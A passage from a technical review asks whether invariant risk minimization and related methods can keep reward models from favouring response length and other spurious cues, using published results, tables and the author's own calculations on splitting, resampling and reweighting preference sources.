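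*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result for a Gaussian model with two environments and one spurious direction. For suitable signal strengths and a high enough dimension, any method that separates the training data with a margin has, with 99% probability, a worst-case error rate of at least 50%. An invariant classifier that separates the data exists, but no method can reliably distinguish it from the other classifiers that separate the data. In simulations with 800 examples in one environment and 100 in the other, IRM beat pooled training in low dimensions and essentially coincided with it in high dimensions.

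The proposed remedy first fits a separate classifier in each environment on half the data, then uses the other half to choose how to combine the classifiers under an invariance constraint. The second stage fits only one weight per environment, so it can't memorise the data. With four preference sources, this would mean training four reward models and then fitting four weights on held-out pairs.

How much this problem affects reward models depends on how developers train them. Zhou, Lin and colleagues' result doesn't apply to a linear reward on 4,096 fixed features once the sources together supply 4,096 pairs, which most do many times over. A fully fine-tuned language model has far more weights than training pairs and could memorise them. But in a single pass over the data, training computes the penalty on each batch before the network has fitted that batch, so memorisation doesn't make the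 penalty vanish. Repeated passes increase the risk that it will (author's observations).

### Benchmarks that made researchers doubt IRM

DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in 2020, is the best-known comparison of methods for generalising to new environments. Kamath and colleagues summarise its result as pooled training achieving state-of-the-art performance when used with current models and data augmentation. In 2021, Aubin and colleagues published the linear unit tests, six small synthetic problems meant to be simple enough to show why a method fails. None of the three invariance methods they tried passed all six. The earlier comparison of IRM with the information bottleneck used some of these problems.

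IRM can outperform pooled training for reasons other than detecting unstable features. Ahuja and colleagues also compared the two methods on regression problems in their study of sample complexity. The table gives the errors at the smallest and largest sample sizes.

| How the data arose | Pooled, 50 samples | IRM, 50 samples | Pooled, 2,000 samples | IRM, 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
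| Hidden common cause | 1.48 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Features caused by the label | 1.57 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With 50 samples, IRM had a lower average error than pooled training in all three cases, including covariate shift, where pooled training has no lasting bias for IRM to correct. With 2,000 samples, IRM's average error was lower only where the features were effects of the label. This supports the earlier suggestion that the penalty partly acts as a general regulariser when data are scarce.

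### Text shortcuts, including length

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent test on text, reported in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They classified Amazon book reviews as helpful or unhelpful, news articles by topic, and film descriptions as thriller or romance. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn each text into 768 fixed features, and trained only a linear classifier on those features.

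They created a misleading cue in each dataset in three ways:

- **Caused by the label:** they inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout the text to match the label in 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other.
- **Hidden common cause:** an unobserved variable influenced both the label and the inserted word.
- **Selection:** they chose which texts to include so that an existing property, such as length, matched the label in 70% and 90% of examples.

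The test data reversed the relation between cue and label. The table gives test accuracy for pooled training, then for IRM.

| Source of the cue | Amazon reviews | News articles | Film descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by the label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

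The selected cue for the news articles and film descriptions was length. In the film training data, most romances had long descriptions and most thrillers had short ones, while the test set contained only romances with short descriptions and thrillers with long ones. IRM raised accuracy on this test set by 49 points but lowered it by 7.8 points on data like the training data. An invariance penalty can therefore stop a text classifier from relying on length when length is the main difference between the environments.

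The results for a hidden common cause are less secure. In the search for λ, pooled training was more accurate than IRM on reversed data at every λ, for all three datasets and all four noise levels, which contradicts the main results. Grunenwald and colleagues then fixed λ at 100 because that value did best or nearly best on reversed data in 31 of 48 settings. A developer wouldn't have any reversed data to guide this choice.

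Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the gap between the environments while keeping the cue's average strength at 85% for two of the three mechanisms, which avoids the confound in Zheng and Teng's experiment. IRM's accuracy on reversed data tended to rise with the gap, and they report that even a very small gap often helped. At λ = 100, the penalty for using only a cue of that average strength outweighs the benefit once the environments are about six percentage points apart (author's calculation). The two measured length rates for preference sources are much closer together than that.

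IRM also remained accurate when the researchers flipped more of the labels at random, but they flipped the same share in both environments. The experiment therefore doesn't test the more dangerous case for preference data, in which some labellers make more mistakes than others. The researchers do report that IRM systematically fails when the strength of a genuine cause of the label varies between environments.

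Two further experiments used meaningful cues. In the first, models used short biographies to distinguish between two professions. The person's gender matched the profession's usual gender 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy on data with the gender pattern reversed from 43% to 79%. For attorneys and paralegals it reached only 47%, slightly worse than guessing. These runs used λ = 1,000.

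The second experiment inserted an actor's name into 5% of film reviews. The name matched the review's sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other.

| Method | Overall test accuracy | Accuracy lost when the name misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 73.9% | 18.6 points |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 14.6 points |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 4.9 points |

The last figure overstates IRM's success because it averages two opposite effects. At λ = 100, a misleading name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points but raised it on positive ones by 5.1. The penalty reversed part of the classifier's response to the name instead of removing it.

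These experiments largely avoid the problems described above because the classifier is linear, has far fewer weights than training examples, and is usually trained on two environments with one designed cue. Grunenwald and colleagues list the frozen language model as a limitation, because IRM may behave differently when the whole network is trained.

### Experiments on reward models and language models

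In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), Wu and Choudhury train what they call a domain-invariant reward model. Their method, DIAL, uses labelled pairs from one setting, the source, and unlabelled responses from another, the target. One part of the network learns preferences from the source with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Another part, the critic, estimates the distance between the internal representations of source and target texts, and the language model learns to reduce that distance.

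The tests of DIAL used Gemma-2b, a language model with about two billion parameters. Compared with a reward model trained only on source preferences, DIAL raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when preferences on English Reddit answers had to transfer to Korean, Thai and Chinese translations. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.3% in the transfer from formal text to noisy internet text, and from 84.5% to 92.0% with only ten labelled safety examples and 130,000 unlabelled ones. In the transfer from short arguments to full essays, DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.508 to 0.556, but two other methods reached 0.558 and 0.562.

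DIAL compares the texts in two settings, whereas the IRM penalty compares how features relate to the labels. Suppose two sources contain the same responses, but one group of labellers prefers long answers and the other prefers short ones. Because the texts are identical, DIAL has no distance to reduce and learns the length preference of whichever source has labels. IRM would detect the conflict. Now suppose one source has short answers and the other has long ones, but labellers apply the same standard to both. DIAL may remove information about length, but the IRM penalty would not encourage this (author's observations). DIAL's gains are therefore not evidence about a penalty across several labelled sources.

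Work on language models that draws on IRM tends to construct its environments. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* treats different surface forms of the same request as environments. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) builds sets of logically equivalent problems, since reasoning datasets don't come divided that way. It also states that nobody had adapted the earlier invariance methods to text generation with LoRA, which fine-tunes a language model by training a small number of added weights. There appears to be no published test of IRMv1 on a text reward model with several labelled preference sources as environments.

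### Do weak benchmarks explain the poor results?

Defenders of IRM reply that many benchmarks can't show a benefit, because the link between the misleading cue and the label barely changes between their environments. Yoshida and Slavakis give figures that fit this reply, from training the same type of network on four image datasets. The correlation between colour and label changes between environments in the two coloured datasets, while in PACS and VLCS the main change is in the kind of image.

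| Dataset | Pooled training | IRMv1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 30.9% | 64.7% | +33.8 points |
| Colored FashionMNIST | 28.4% | 74.3% | +45.9 points |
| PACS | 76.7% | 75.5% | −1.2 points |
| VLCS | 57.7% | 58.4% | +0.7 points |

They also varied the difference between two environments in a regression with five causes and five effects of the label. The noise scale was 0.2 in one environment and 2, 1 or 0.6 in the other. As the second scale fell from 2 to 1 to 0.6, the average squared weight that IRMv1 put on the effects rose from 0.21 to 0.46 to 0.69. Bringing the scales together also lowered the average noise, which may explain part of this rise (author's observation).

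Results on text follow the same pattern. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, a 2021 study of natural language inference by Dranker and colleagues found that IRM helped little when the environments were the genres of MNLI, such as fiction and government reports. IRM did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. IRM also showed no consistent advantage on WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts that includes text.

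The reply is a convincing defence of IRM as a method, and the benchmarks of Zhou, Li and colleagues, where IRM's lead barely changed with the spread, are only weak evidence against it. But it doesn't address Kamath and colleagues' example or the results on overfitting, which hold even when the environments differ substantially. A developer with three or four preference sources also has little reason for optimism. Those sources are existing datasets with similar length biases, so they resemble the genres of MNLI more than the two environments of Colored MNIST.

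## Can splitting or resampling the sources supply the missing variation?

Splitting a source adds environments, but this helps only if the biases differ between the parts, which they don't in a random split. A split by topic or date may produce useful differences, though it can also make quality look like an unstable predictor of preference. Developers can make the length bias differ as much as they like by resampling pairs according to whether the longer response won, but this adds variation along only one direction.

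### Splits that add environments without variation

Splitting each of sources A, B and C in half at random adds no new variation, because the two halves of a source have the same average biases. The condition E > d_s appears to hold only because there are now six environments for three biases. In the environment-difference matrix, each difference between two sources now appears four times and each difference between two halves of the same source is zero, so the whole matrix is multiplied by four. Its rank stays at two, its smallest eigenvalue stays at zero, and γ stays at 0.2, so the combination of length, lists and tone that misled IRM is as hard to detect as before (author's derivation).

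Sampling error can hide this in real data. With 10,000 pairs in each half and features of variance 1, it typically makes the measured biases of the two halves differ by about 0.014. A matrix computed from such estimates will almost always have full rank, but the extra variation is noise. Splitting also doesn't reduce the total number of pairs needed, because in the sample-size formula of Zhou and colleagues, doubling the number of environments only halves the number of pairs needed in each (author's calculations).

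### Splits by topic, date or labeller

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) gives a condition for dividing a single dataset safely. The dividing variable must be neither the label nor anything the label affects. The label then depends on its true causes in the same way in every part. A variable that precedes the label in time meets this condition. The paper leaves open whether such a split reveals which features are the causes.

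The topic of a prompt and the date of a comparison both come before the label. Whether splitting by either adds a new direction depends on how the biases change between the parts. Source A has average biases of 1.0 for length, 0.4 for lists and 0.2 for tone. The table shows what happens when A is split into equal halves and used alongside B and C (author's calculations).

| Split of source A | Biases in the two halves | γ | Smallest eigenvalue |
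|---|---|---|---|
| At random | (1.0, 0.4, 0.2) in both | 0.2 | 0 |
| By a topic that trades length for lists | (1.1, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0 |
| By a topic that changes only length | (1.3, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.070 |

In the second row, the halves differ but both lie on the plane that already contains A, B and C. Only the last split reveals the hidden combination.

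Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting on arbitrary variables can create diverse environments and still destroy the invariance that the method is meant to find. A clean-up step that seems sensible can do this. Suppose the labeller prefers the better response in 72.5% of pairs, and a second judge, whose errors are independent of the labeller's, picks it in 80%. A developer puts the pairs on which the judge agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in another. The label favours the better response in 91% of the first group and 40% of the second (author's calculation), although the original labelling did not vary. The groups differ because the split depends on the label, and the penalty would treat quality as a highly unstable cue.

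Labeller identity comes before the label but directly influences it. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) excludes such variables as a basis for splitting, along with variables that the label affects. A split by labeller may expose different tastes for length, but it will also expose different error rates, which make the penalty suppress quality. Splitting by topic carries the same risk if labellers are more reliable on some topics than on others.

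### Can an algorithm find a useful split?

In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) propose EIIL, a method that needs no environment labels. It starts from a reference model, usually one trained on the pooled data. It holds this model fixed and assigns the training examples to two environments to make the invariance penalty as large as possible. It then trains a new model on those environments, using IRM or another method that requires environment labels.

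The table compares EIIL with pooled training and with a method given the correct environment or group labels. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, on which classifiers perform worse for some identity groups than for others.

| Dataset | Measure | Pooled training | EIIL | Labels supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
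| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

EIIL beat the supplied environments on Colored MNIST because it can separate examples more sharply than they do. Creager and colleagues prove that, for a model relying only on the spurious feature, a split that most violates invariance puts every example where that feature matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. But finding such a split requires knowing the spurious feature or having a reference model that relies on it. When they reduced Colored MNIST's label noise below 10%, the model trained on pooled data learned shape instead of colour, and EIIL failed.

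Preference data could easily produce the same failure. In the earlier example, quality agrees with the label in 72.5% of pairs and length independently agrees in 59%, so the pooled reward model always scores the better response higher. EIIL would put the pairs this model orders correctly in one environment and the pairs it gets wrong in the other. The better response is preferred in every pair in the first environment and in none in the second, while the longer response is preferred in 59% of pairs in both. An invariant learner trained on these environments would keep length and discard quality (author's calculation).

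A better algorithm can't remove this difficulty in general. Lin and colleagues describe pooled data in which one cue matches the label 75% of the time and another 85%. The data could come from two hidden environments where the first cue matches 75% of the time in both, while the second matches 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Or the second cue might match 85% of the time in both, while the first matches 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Pooling produces the same distribution in either case, so we cannot tell from the pooled data which cue is stable. Their theorem extends this to any pooled distribution of features and labels with spurious features.

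They also built the second case as an image dataset, with colour as the stable cue and shape as the unstable one. EIIL's test accuracy on it was 17.8%, compared with 84.7% for IRM with the true environments. A developer with several preference sources already knows which source each pair came from, but the result applies to any search for further divisions within a source.

### What extra information is enough?

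ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, uses side information recorded with each example, such as a time or place. A small network sees only this information and assigns examples to environments so as to maximise the penalty, while the main model learns to minimise it. The method needs two conditions:

- Once the invariant features are known, no division based on the side information helps to predict the label.
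- For every spurious feature, at least one such division changes its relation to the label.

Under some further assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient, and that if either fails, the method chooses the wrong features. Their main theorem is about keeping or dropping whole features. So it doesn't cover weighted combinations like the one that survived in sources A, B and C (author's observation).

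In their experiments, ZIN's accuracy varied with the side information it was given. On a version of CelebA where the task was to detect smiling and gender was the misleading cue, ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one recorded attribute, the same as pooled training, and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% when given environments based on gender. In a task of classifying land cover from satellite data, ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy in a new region when given location and 62.5% when given climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to climate itself helping to predict land cover, which breaks the first condition.

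How the data is split also matters. In a house price prediction task, IRM trained on houses grouped into five ten-year construction periods had a worst-case squared error of 0.68, about the same as pooled training at 0.67. ZIN learned its own split from the same construction years and reduced the error to 0.48.

For preference data, the date, the prompt's language and the models that wrote the responses could all serve as side information if labellers are equally reliable across them and changes in them coincide with changes in bias. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) extend this approach in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* by letting the penalty's weight adjust during training, but they name insufficient diversity among environments as one reason the earlier method can fail.

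### Resampling a source to rates of 0.3 and 0.7

Across open preference datasets, the longer response wins 56–63% of the time, according to Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*. Resampling can produce a much wider range. Take a source of 10,000 pairs in which the longer response won 5,900. Put 825 of those pairs in one set with 1,925 pairs that the shorter response won. This set has a longer-preferred rate of 0.3, and the remaining 7,250 pairs have a rate of 0.7, so the developer discards nothing. (The calculations in this example and in the reply below are the author's own.)

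Each pair scores +1 if the longer response won and −1 if the shorter one did. The average score is −0.4 in the first set and +0.4 in the second, so γ is 0.8. γ was 0.12 for the four illustrative text sources, whose rates ranged from 0.56 to 0.62. If training gives every pair equal weight, length now drops out at a λ of about 4 instead of 246.

All of this new variation lies along one line. Let m₊ be the average of the winner's features minus the loser's among pairs that the longer response won, and m₋ the same average among the others. A set with rate p has average biases p·m₊ + (1 − p)·m₋, so two sets with rates p and p′ differ by

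(p − p′)·(m₊ − m₋).

Further sets with rates of 0.4 or 0.5 would add environments but no new direction. Resampling one source on length therefore raises the rank of the environment-difference matrix by at most one. That can be enough if length is the only bias, as in the film descriptions that Grunenwald and colleagues selected by length, but not if there are eight separate biases.

The resampled sets also depend on the label, so the earlier warning applies. Quality agrees with the label at the same rate in both sets if it is independent of length given the winner. But suppose the better response won 78% of the pairs that the longer response won and 64.6% of the others, which still gives 72.5% overall. Quality then agrees with the label in 69% of pairs in the first set and 74% in the second, so it also incurs a penalty.

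### Why not balance the data or penalise length directly?

Resampling this way requires measuring length in every pair. With those measurements, one could instead train on equal numbers of pairs won by longer and shorter responses, or subtract a length penalty from the reward. In the example, if training weights the two resampled sets equally, the average longer-preferred rate is 0.5. If length and quality are also independent given the winner, pooled training gives length no weight even with λ at zero, which leaves no length effect for the invariance penalty to remove.

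Developers can also reduce a reward model's length bias after training. *One Bias After Another* compares the model's internal activations on verbose and concise versions of correct answers, takes the average difference as a length direction, and projects that direction out of the activations. This reduced length bias on grade-school mathematics without lowering accuracy on the concise answers.

A defender of resampling can reply that it also exposes unmeasured biases if they are correlated with length. Suppose the response with more jargon wins 60% of the pairs that the longer response won and 48% of the others. It then wins 51.6% of the pairs in one resampled set and 56.4% in the other. This difference gives the penalty some signal about jargon, even though the developer never looked for it.

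But that range of 4.8 points is slightly narrower than the 5.4-point range for quality in the same example, so the penalty has as much reason to suppress quality as jargon. The reward model can also hide the variation by combining features. On the +1/−1 scale, the average jargon bias is 0.032 in one set and 0.128 in the other. The combination

jargon − 0.12·length

has an average of 0.08 in both. A reward that favours jargon and slightly penalises length would therefore keep most of the jargon bias at almost no penalty. Other sources would have to expose that combination. The reply is correct that resampling carries information about unmeasured biases, but with two sets it gives little reason to expect the penalty to remove them.

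### Correcting length can shift reliance to other cues

In the length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, described earlier, average responses fell from 204 tokens to 170 under the strongest penalty. Average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 56% to 41%, while multiple-choice accuracy did not change. The same training without the length penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

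Reweighting the training pairs can have similar side effects. Wang and colleagues estimated how each of 74,508 Skywork pairs affected a reward model's losses on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the length and formatting of right and wrong answers, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% where style favoured the wrong answer and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where it favoured the right one. Overall accuracy barely changed. Reweighting by length alone overcorrected and lowered accuracy on a separate benchmark much more than the first method did, which suggests that length doesn't capture everything that needs correcting.

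The largest side effect was on requests that a model should answer but might wrongly refuse. Accuracy on these requests fell by 44.1 points, to 52.2%, when the helpful answer had the more elaborate style. Helpful answers are usually longer than refusals, and Wang and colleagues traced the fall largely to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. Using separate targets for each subject reduced the losses on RM-Bench but lowered the score on the other benchmark by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the first version.

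Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found too little reported evidence to show that any of them had removed a bias instead of moving it. They prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't show which happened, because the shift may appear only in what a language model writes after training against the corrected reward. An invariance penalty is also computed on existing responses, so a low value doesn't show whether a bias was removed or moved. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a model against the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of its responses.
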